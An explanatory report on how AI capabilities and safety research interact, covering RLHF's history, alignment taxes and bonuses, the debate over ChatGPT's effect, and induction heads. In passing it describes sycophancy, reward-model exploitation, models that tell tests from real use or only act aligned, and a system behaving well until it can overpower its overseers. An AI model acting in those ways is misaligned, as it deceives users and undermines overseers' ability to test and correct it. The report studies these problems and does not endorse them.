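# AI capabilities research and AI safety research: how they depend on each other, and whether finding AI's dangers requires understanding how it works

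## What capabilities research and safety research are, and what is in dispute

Capabilities research is work meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply, such as training a model to write longer computer programs. Safety research is work meant to find, measure or reduce the harm that AI systems could cause, such as checking whether the same model will help someone break into a hospital's network. Arguments about the two mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The companies that build these models employ both kinds of researchers.

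Safety research covers a lot of ground. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, sort it with a formula from industrial safety:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs loosely represent interaction. A chemical plant becomes less risky if its owners use milder chemicals (a smaller hazard), build far from town (less exposure) or give the workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). In AI safety research, alignment research reduces the hazard by working to make a system pursue what its developers intend. Monitoring research, which looks for misuse and hidden functions, reduces exposure. Robustness research reduces vulnerability by helping systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Hendrycks and Mazeika add a fourth area, systemic safety, for risks that arise in the organisations and society around a system.

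Others divide the field differently. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a meeting of AI scientists, divides it by stage into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening once they are in use. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates alignment from security (stopping theft or sabotage of its models) and from safeguards (stopping people from using them dangerously). That separation makes sense because thieves can steal even a perfectly aligned model. No scheme has become standard, and Ren, Basart and colleagues complain in *Safetywashing* (2024) that the field "remains poorly defined and inconsistently measured".

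### How developers train a large model

Developers train large AI models on examples instead of writing out their instructions, as they would for an ordinary program. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the process. Developers start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units ("neurons") joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. In pre-training, the long first stage, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. With text, the network usually has to predict the next fragment of a passage. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual text, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised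 chips.

Engineers choose the network's layout, its training data and the measure of error, but not which patterns the network learns. In an image model, early layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to faces or objects, without any programmer having written edge detectors. Developers can read every weight in the finished model, but the weights have no labels explaining what they do.

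Post-training then adapts this base model to its use. One of the main techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and the training process rewards the kind they rate highly. For mathematics or programming, developers can reward answers that a computer verifies as correct. Here too, developers set a target and get whatever weights happen to meet it. Human approval is an imperfect target, and Bengio and colleagues report that models trained on it sometimes pander to the user, which researchers call sycophancy.

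Nobody designed the inner workings of a trained model, so people have to investigate it much as they would a natural object. Behavioural testing means judging a model only by its outputs for chosen inputs. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside the model.

### Why the line blurs

If a user asks a model to summarise a lease and point out unusual clauses, a model that reads legal English badly will fail, however carefully its developers trained it to follow requests. Doing what someone intends takes competence, so improvements in alignment and capability can look identical from the outside, and sometimes they are the same improvement.

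Safety research on truthfulness can also advance capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika break truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the system is right) and honesty. A more accurate model is a more capable one, so researchers who raise truthfulness by raising accuracy have advanced capabilities, even if they consider their work safety research. An unintended gain in capability from safety research is called a capabilities externality. Capabilities research can also benefit safety. Pre-training makes models more accurate and easier to adapt, and it also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring.

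The distinction between capabilities and safety research partly holds if one separates a system's aims from how well it achieves them. An electrician who wires a house well but pads the bill is capable but badly aligned with the customer, while a well-meaning apprentice is aligned but less capable. Even faster chips, which seem to advance only capabilities, can improve alignment, because models trained with more computing power also tend to give answers closer to what users wanted.

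Developers may also have to give up performance or money to make a system safer, a loss called the alignment tax. When a safety measure improves the system's performance instead, the gain is called an alignment bonus. Bengio and colleagues list the possible trade-off between stronger safeguards and a system's usefulness among the challenges facing policymakers. Researchers have to measure case by case whether a technique brings a tax or a bonus.

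### Attempts to draw the line

Researchers' ultimate hopes are a poor test of whether their work is capabilities or safety research. The immediate aim of the work, meaning what its experiments try to improve, is a better one. *When capabilities work is the safe bet*, an online essay, considers someone who believes that one type of AI would be much safer than the alternatives. That person has a reason to make the safer type more capable, so that it reaches superhuman ability first. Their motive is protective, but the work is still ordinary capabilities research. The essay attaches probabilities to the choice and warns readers not to take them seriously, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

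Hendrycks and Mazeika classify research by its effect on risk. They imagine a researcher who tries to improve model A's score on some safety measure. Model B scores better on that measure but no better on general tasks such as classifying images, while model C scores better on both. They argue that model B is the clearer gain for safety, because greater general capability can prevent harm or enable it. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page from an AI safety textbook, gives the example of more capable language models, which are better at avoiding harmful answers but may also be better at deceiving people. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask safety researchers to measure both safety and general capability, and to improve the ratio of the first to the second. The wider aim is differential progress, which means advancing protective work faster than the work that creates the danger.

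This standard is demanding, and it at least requires numbers. But a project's effects often show up years later, in other people's work. Interpretability tools that let a safety team inspect a model may also help an engineer improve its performance. People also disagree about which effects are good. A researcher who thinks alignment is extremely hard will regard most present safety work as useless or even harmful, while an optimist will count RLHF as real progress. And the ratio can improve while the total danger increases, if capability rises far enough.

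The forum writer leogao, in *the special case fallacy*, gives a different reason for the distinction. leogao disputes the argument that capabilities work must be good for safety because being safe is a special case of being capable. Going to the moon is a special case of getting away from the earth, and a ladder gets you further from the earth, but no one should build ladders as a step towards the moon. leogao's stronger point is that average-case and worst-case performance compete for the same resources. Training a network to resist deliberately misleading inputs generally makes it less capable overall. leogao suggests that this happens because of superposition, the storage of many concepts in overlapping patterns of neurons. Packing in more concepts raises average ability, but the overlaps create interference that an attacker can exploit.

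One reader replied that none of this is needed, since making a system better at pursuing arbitrary goals is unlikely to make it safe unless someone also steers it better. Another thought that alignment research should look far more like capabilities research, but conceded that this rests on an unpopular view. The post offers superposition as an intuition and reports no experiment. The competition it describes applies most clearly to a network whose size and training are fixed. Pre-training added resources and, according to Hendrycks and Mazeika, raised both accuracy and robustness. So attention to the worst case is a decent mark of safety work, but it doesn't follow that every gain in ordinary performance makes a system less safe.

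One alignment researcher has proposed classifying research on two scales instead of by its impact. The first runs from average-case to worst-case performance. The second runs from engineering, through the scientific study of models' behaviour, to the study of their internal workings. Under this proposal, capabilities research is work near the average-case and engineering ends of the scales, and the clearest example is making models larger. Alignment research is work near the opposite ends, studying models' internal workings with the worst case in mind. RLHF falls between the two, and most machine-learning research belongs to neither because it improves performance in some narrow application.

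Researchers can apply this scheme before they know what a project will lead to, which is an advantage over the ratio. Its weakness is that it builds a disputed answer into a definition. It places the study of internal workings closer to "alignment" than it places behavioural testing, but people disagree about which of the two finds more dangers.

### Safety teams inside the companies that build the models

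Some of the confusion arises because people worried about advanced AI helped found the leading AI companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind (now part of Google), had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. OpenAI's founding statement emphasized how much damage human-level AI could do if built or used badly. Researchers who left OpenAI then set up Anthropic as a more safety-minded alternative. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that a major reason the company exists is its belief that safety research has to happen on frontier systems. Other researchers dispute that belief.

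The same document divides the company's research into "capabilities", "alignment capabilities" (new training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (finding out whether those methods worked). It counts RLHF as alignment capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that people dispute whether RLHF was "really" safety research, given its obvious commercial value, and answers that it was, because later safety methods depended on it. By 2026 Anthropic listed separate teams for alignment, for interpretability and for stress-testing the full extent of its models' abilities.

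One commentator has mocked this arrangement by imagining a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Shell do fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace does fossil fuel safety, and they all go to the same parties. The comparison shows how odd it is for people who fear a technology to work where others are racing to build it, but it has limits, some of which the commentator points out. Oil companies give Greenpeace nothing it needs, whereas AI companies pay safety teams well and give them the newest models to study. A shaming campaign would also hurt the companies most responsive to shame, and could let less careful ones take the lead. It is also normal for a manufacturer to employ people to make its products safe, as aircraft manufacturers do with engineers who work to prevent crashes.

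The aircraft comparison, however, assumes that the safety engineers have some power to ground a plane. In July 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke was leaving OpenAI as it merged safety and research under a new vice-president. Chen (2026) also reported, in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, that one executive would run both sets of teams. Such a merger might bring safety staff closer to the models or make them easier to overrule, and the new structure alone doesn't show which. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

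The sharpest break came in October, when OpenAI confirmed it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers say OpenAI put its corporate interests before safety. An outsider can't tell from the public statements which account is right, but on either account one part of the "community" could dismiss members of the other.

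### Two claims and an objection

The complementarity claim is that capabilities research and safety research are good for each other. This can mean that each helps the other or that each is necessary to the other, and either might be true in only one direction.

Capabilities research sometimes helps safety, as with pre-training. It is harder to say whether safety research requires it. Anthropic thinks that much safety research cannot proceed without frontier models. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected safety problems require no advance in capabilities, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to produce any advances they do need. But if safety researchers use those advances, their work still depends on capabilities research, even though others did it.

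RLHF is the standard example of safety research helping capabilities research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might develop beyond human level, suggests that capabilities research may also need safety research, because people cannot make good use of a system they cannot control, and alignment difficulties could therefore become a bottleneck. The report makes this conjecture in passing and otherwise assumes that researchers will solve alignment well enough. Companies already sell models whose safeguards are known to fail, which suggests that any such need is a matter of degree. Even if the two kinds of research help each other, the total danger can still grow.

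The understanding claim is that identifying an AI system's dangers requires first understanding how it works. "Understand" could mean any of three things. A researcher may have a theory of goals and training, meaning an account of what a training process rewards and what behaviour is likely to follow, without having examined any particular model. She may know how a model behaves, from testing it or watching people use it. Or she may know its internal mechanisms well enough to trace how it arrives at an output.

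"Identify" is just as loose, because it can cover five tasks. Sycophancy illustrates them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that praises a user's haiku without mentioning that the syllable count is wrong.

| Task | What it involves for sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Suspecting a danger | Reasoning that a model trained on human approval may learn to flatter |
| Demonstrating it | Producing a clear instance, such as the undeserved praise for the haiku |
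| Estimating its likelihood | Finding out how often it happens across the requests that real users make |
| Ruling it out | Showing that no request sets it off, including requests nobody has tried |
| Repairing it | Changing the model or its training so that the flattery stops and nothing else breaks |

A rough knowledge of how RLHF works is enough to suspect sycophancy, and anyone with access to a chatbot can demonstrate it without understanding the model's internal mechanisms. Ruling it out from behaviour alone is much harder, because testers can try only so many inputs, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic made a related argument for interpretability in 2023. A model that passes very hard tests may be aligned or may only be acting as if it were, and the company thought it nearly impossible to tell which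 by other approaches but "merely very difficult" by examining the model's internals. Anthropic was expressing a hope about a young method, and three years later Bengio and colleagues still describe interpretability and verification tools as dependent on assumptions and rarely competitive in practice.

If all three kinds of knowledge count as understanding, the claim is nearly trivial, because nobody can identify a danger in a system they know nothing about. It becomes worth testing when it specifies a kind of understanding and a task, for example that ruling out deception requires knowledge of internal mechanisms.

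The main counterargument is that capabilities may advance faster than protection, even if the two kinds of research help each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety work at each level of capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that automating AI research could widen the gap, because safety is harder to measure than capability and may therefore be harder to speed up.

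## Human feedback training: a safety method that helped produce ChatGPT

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that RLHF could train modern AI systems. By early 2022, OpenAI had applied it to GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and its analysts could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster. People who worry about AI still disagree about whether RLHF has made the world safer.

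### From human judgements to a trained model

Many tasks are easier to judge than to specify. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary of a news article, but most people who read two summaries can say which they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns preferences like these into a score for a training algorithm to increase. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT.

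OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that about 40 contractors had written to a range of requests. This stage, known as supervised fine-tuning, involves no comparisons between answers, so it isn't RLHF in the narrow sense. How much the later stages add to it became a central point in the argument over ChatGPT.

Next came the comparisons. The model wrote between four and nine answers to the same request, and a contractor ranked them. Ranking four answers settles six pairs, and ranking nine settles 36. OpenAI used the pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score. Suppose that for request x the contractor preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻. The reward model's error on that pair, called its loss, is

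loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the gap between two scores into a probability that the contractor prefers y⁺. If y⁺ scores one point higher than y⁻, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If y⁺ scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so training raises the score of y⁺ relative to that of y⁻. Only the gap between scores matters, as with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other.

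In the last stage, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to earn higher scores. Nobody has to read these answers, which keeps the cost down. But the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained hard against it can learn to exploit its mistakes, a flaw that researchers later used to test methods of auditing models. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that the imitation stage had produced:

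objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

In this formula, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to request x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the imitation-stage model would give it. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so an answer that has become 100 times likelier loses about 0.09 points of reward. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point but limits how much it learns from the feedback.

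Human feedback training relies on the preferences of particular people. Any two of OpenAI's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and they followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Ouyang and colleagues therefore say that they aligned the model with a specific group's preferences, and don't claim to have aligned it with human values in general.

### Why Christiano worked on it

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was for people, perhaps with AI assistance, to evaluate its actions and then train it to take actions they rated highly. He also expected simple versions of this to have problems, because people may be unable to judge the consequences of an advanced system's actions, and a system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers.

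He was more interested in schemes meant to overcome those problems. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. In another, iterated amplification, people use AI assistants to evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. All such schemes require a system to learn from scarce and expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical. Nobody could test the harder schemes until someone had made the basic one work. Ouyang and colleagues likewise call RLHF an important building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems.

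Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the first demonstration in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their co-authors included Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The team trained software to control simulated robots and play old Atari games. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. A reward model learned from these choices while the software trained to earn higher scores from it, and people continued to make new comparisons throughout training. The loss was essentially the one given above, adjusted for a 10% chance that the person chose at random.

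After training on 700 human comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' true scoring formulas. The method did less well on Atari games. It never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the driving game Enduro it beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made scoring formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. People gave feedback on under 1% of what the systems did. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that human labour cost about $36 and computing $25.

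In one variant, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, and the reward model captured only part of what mattered. In the table-tennis game Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The researchers could see this by watching the game and explain it from how the training worked, without tracing anything inside the network.

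Christiano and colleagues were trying to make AI pursue goals that people cannot easily write down, and they cite worries about misaligned AI as a reason. But they depended on capabilities research. Their reinforcement learning algorithms came from people who wanted machines to play games and control robots better. In mid-2017, Christiano tried RLHF on language models, using an older kind of network, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. A larger team at OpenAI completed its first language project in 2019, after the company had developed much better language models for reasons Christiano says were unrelated to alignment.

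### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Ouyang and colleagues found that OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, or weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, at 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples that helped it follow instructions. On tasks where the model should use only the text a user supplies, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

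The imitation and reinforcement stages for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the requests OpenAI's customers made, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. A company that did not care about safety could still see this as a business reason to invest in alignment.

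RLHF also made the model worse at several standard tests, a loss known as an alignment tax. OpenAI therefore tried a variant that mixed in more of GPT-3's original training by adding a term to the objective, γ × average log π(x′), which rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text x′ well. The figures below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no worked examples in the prompt. Each test has its own scale, and higher scores are better.

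| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with ordinary text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading comprehension with reasoning about numbers) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Mixing in ordinary text recovered much of the lost performance, and on HellaSwag it turned a loss into a gain. On DROP most of the loss remained, but the comparisons weren't the main cause, since imitation alone had already lowered the score to 15.8. The tax was smaller when the prompt included worked examples, with the mixed version matching GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and coming within two points of it on DROP. OpenAI also tried raising β on the smallest model, but even 100 times the normal penalty did not undo the losses.

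Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low alignment tax for safety reasons, because developers have an incentive to use the unaligned model if the aligned one is noticeably worse at useful work. The same incentive makes it hard to separate RLHF's value as a safety method from its commercial value, since developers are most likely to adopt a safety method that also improves the product.

InstructGPT was only modestly safer in the everyday sense. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but had no advantage without that request. When asked for offensive language, it was far more toxic than GPT-3 because it had become better at doing what people asked. Ouyang and colleagues regard this obedience as perhaps the model's greatest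 limitation.

### When alignment costs performance and when it adds to it

Anthropic's researchers had already seen signs that large models might avoid the tax. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest alignment measures did not compromise the performance of large models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then applied full RLHF to models of many sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. They had people compare pairs of replies to build two datasets. For the helpfulness data, people asked the model for assistance and picked the better reply. For the harmlessness data, people tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the worse reply, so that training could steer the model away from it.

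Small models did much worse on tests of knowledge and common sense after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about equally well when it did. Bai and colleagues called this an alignment bonus. They found the same pattern in models specialised in programming. The large ones wrote better code after RLHF, though the human feedback contained almost no code.

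The coding gain was modest, however, and a well-chosen prompt improved the original programming model slightly more than RLHF did. Bai and colleagues also warn that people had given feedback on the answers of 52-billion-parameter models, so the training may have been better suited to large models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model scored lower on HellaSwag after plain RLHF, while Anthropic's smaller models scored higher. The two companies posed multiple-choice questions differently. Anthropic listed the options in the question, which it found helped large models and hurt small ones, whereas OpenAI compared the probabilities the model assigned to each option.

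Still, Bai and colleagues note that anyone who had studied only small models would have concluded that RLHF damages performance. This matters for the complementarity claim because more capable models made the safety method work better, and the method then made those models more useful.

The helpfulness and harmlessness halves of their training data also conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. The conflict affected larger models less. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight, the smallest model's accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4%, and the largest model's by only 1.5%.

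Later work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, has mostly found trade-offs between safety and ability. In *Safety Tax* (2025), reasoning training made a model better at reasoning but less safe, and subsequent safety training restored its safety but removed some of its reasoning ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) adds that, of the two safety datasets in that experiment, the one that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more.

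*SAVeR²* (2026) gives the tax an exact definition. Let J(θ₀) be a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) its performance afterwards. The change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

and there is a tax only if Δ is negative. This definition charges the whole loss to safety training, because the clock starts after reasoning training has already made the model less safe. One could equally start from the model as it was before reasoning training and count the lost safety as a cost of capability.

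These findings are compatible with Anthropic's bonus. The results probably differ because RLHF at OpenAI and Anthropic trained models to follow instructions as well as to avoid harm, and following instructions helps on most tests. The reasoning experiments added safety training to models that could already follow instructions, so they came closer to measuring how much harmlessness training alone lowers performance. If this explanation is right, the bonus came largely from training models to be helpful, which is also what customers pay for.

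The survey's definition of the safety tax as an inevitable loss is too strong given Anthropic's results, but the survey also reports that existing remedies leave a slight loss. One study found that merging models worked best among the remedies for language models in general. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes others for reasoning models, such as freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning during safety training, or using safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning. *SAVeR²* proposes warming up the model on safety-related reasoning, selecting training examples of moderate difficulty, and then applying reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. Developers who train reasoning models therefore still have to work to avoid a tax that RLHF once seemed to have eliminated.

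### Did RLHF make ChatGPT?

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected in the comments. He argued that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, and he estimated that this had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of this to RLHF, which he considered almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

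Christiano replied that other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users and had put it on a website that anyone could easily use. The underlying model had also improved considerably since GPT-3, and the public hadn't noticed how good such models had become. He thought that training the model to imitate good conversations would have had nearly the same effect.

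InstructGPT partly tests that last point, because OpenAI compared the finished model with one that had gone through only the imitation stage. Contractors preferred the finished model 73% of the time. Askell and colleagues also found that models trained to rank answers did much better than models trained to imitate good ones. So "nearly as well" seems to overstate how well imitation works. But Habryka's account also gives RLHF too much credit, since InstructGPT's imitation stage had already improved considerably on GPT-3, and contractors' preferences don't show how many people would have used a slightly worse chatbot.

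Both men looked for evidence in other products. OpenAI had released two models a few months apart, the first trained on answers that people rated highly and the second with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference, though others pointed out that the models' original training data might have differed too. Habryka cited the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became notorious for hostility towards its users. Another writer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that the alternatives could not produce a viable product. Another participant thought that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Nobody in the exchange claimed to know how Microsoft had trained it.

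One commenter suggested that the two methods might produce similarly good answers but differ more in how well they prevent bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about bad answers because they can bring bad publicity. If that is right, RLHF helped sell ChatGPT partly because it made the chatbot safer, and no one could have gained the safety benefit without also gaining the commercial one.

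### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano's other defence was that RLHF was coming anyway. He believed that John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI he credited with building ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka wasn't convinced, because Schulman had safety motives of his own and might have held back if persuaded that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Better evidence would be a company with no ties to Christiano's circle that had built its own RLHF system early, and Habryka knew of none. He noted that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was actually nearer two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

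Another reader objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, as this defence assumes, Christiano's work did neither harm nor good. Christiano answered that most work in science and engineering matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that how people do it matters too. This is a fair reply, but his work could also have done harm in both of these ways.

His argument that the work did more good than harm depends on its timing, which he said favoured safety. His team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial importance, which gave alignment researchers an early start on the next problems. Once RLHF was worth a lot of money, others would have developed it for that reason, so in his view the team's early work mainly benefited safety.

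The argument is coherent, but it depends on safety researchers having used their early start well. Christiano had expected debate and similar techniques to start giving interesting results with fairly small language models, but conceded that he had underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Most of the work that built on RLHF did not succeed with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, since safety researchers could have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF.

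### How much sooner?

The importance of Habryka's $10 billion depends on how much money was already going into AI. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including spending inside large companies, so $10 billion would have increased it by 2% to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept an increase of that size. He estimated that it would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, one to two weeks closer. If investment rose for only a single year, he guessed less than one week.

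Habryka thought these dollars would speed up AGI more than average, because much of the money would go to companies directly trying to build it. He suggested multiplying the effect by three to five.

| Assumption | Christiano's estimate | With Habryka's multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment rises by 2–5% | 1–2 weeks | 3–10 weeks |
| Investment rises by 2–5% for one year only | Under 1 week | Under 3–5 weeks |

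Christiano's overall estimate for the release of ChatGPT was 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka's was higher, at 8 to 16 weeks, because he allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. The two men had seemed far apart at first, but the gap between their ranges is only four weeks.

These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its effect to RLHF, which would be at least 1.5 to 5 of the 3 to 10 weeks in the table. Christiano would put RLHF's effect much lower. He "wildly" guessed that all his work at OpenAI, including early language model training as well as RLHF, had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

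Almost every input is a guess, including the $10 billion. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after seeing the UBS figures, which would bring the $10 billion to $15 billion, or 3% to 7.5% of the total. Another commenter doubted that the large technology companies could use more than about $50 billion in 2023. Adding the $100 billion that Habryka allowed for start-ups would give a total of $150 billion, and his original $10 billion would be almost 7% of that. The conversion from money to weeks relies on Christiano's intuition about how investment grows and how quickly its returns diminish, and the multiplier relies on Habryka's intuition about where the money went. The arithmetic is useful mainly for showing which assumptions affect the answer, and the multiplier affects it most.

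The table also omits considerations that nobody in the exchange could express in dollars. Habryka worried at least as much about the number of companies entering the field as about the date of AGI. He thought that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing AI laboratories, and that having both in the race would make regulation harder. One reader expected it to make regulation easier, because large companies often welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Christiano thought that ChatGPT had made people aware of what AI could do, and that avoiding RLHF would only have delayed progress, which would then have come more abruptly.

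It also leaves out any reduction in danger, and a delay of a few weeks matters only as much as the safety work people would do in that time. Christiano expected most effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous, because only then could they study the relevant failures directly. If he is right, losing a few weeks in 2023 did little harm. Someone who thinks safety research needs many years of theoretical work before such systems arrive should mind the loss more.

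## Induction heads: interpretability findings that informed new model designs

Capabilities researchers adopted RLHF as a whole method from safety research. Interpretability has helped them less directly, by explaining existing models in ways they could use to design new ones. In one well-documented case, researchers at Anthropic found a small mechanism in language models and named it the induction head. In December 2022, a team designing a kind of language model that needs less compute based its work on that finding.

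### How an induction head works

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Many of these layers contain attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. Its output at position i is a weighted average of the values up to that point:

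output(i) = Σ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ / Σ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ), summing over all j ≤ i

The better the query at position i matches the key at position j, the more the head copies from position j.

Suppose the text so far is A B C A. A model with an induction head will tend to predict B next, because B followed A last time. This takes two attention steps in different layers. In the first, a head uses position to find the token just before each token, and copies a record of it into that token's place.

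| Position | Token | Record added by the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A came before |
| 3 | C | B came before |
| 4 | A | C came before |

In the second step, the induction head matches by content. Its query at position 4 is the current token, A, and its keys are the records in the right-hand column. The match is at position 2, so the head copies the token there, B, and makes B a more likely prediction.

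The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens, so the model isn't relying on a memorised list of common phrases. The rule can also lead to wrong predictions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares models' predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. Afterwards, the models were much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

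### The link to learning from context

A language model given three English sentences with French translations, then a fourth English sentence, will often translate the fourth into French, even though its weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is much of the reason a single model is useful for many tasks. It also concerns safety researchers, because a model's behaviour is harder to anticipate after a long prompt.

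Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They studied 34 transformers during training and measured in-context learning as the gap between a model's loss on the 50th token of a passage and its loss on the 500th. After roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, this gap jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4. At a gap of 0.4, the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, formed none and gained little in-context learning.

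Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so the researchers also intervened. They changed the design so that each token's key included part of the previous token's key:

new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns α, which controls the mixture, during training. The change does the first head's job in advance, so a single layer should be enough for an induction head. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The researchers also removed individual heads from trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads.

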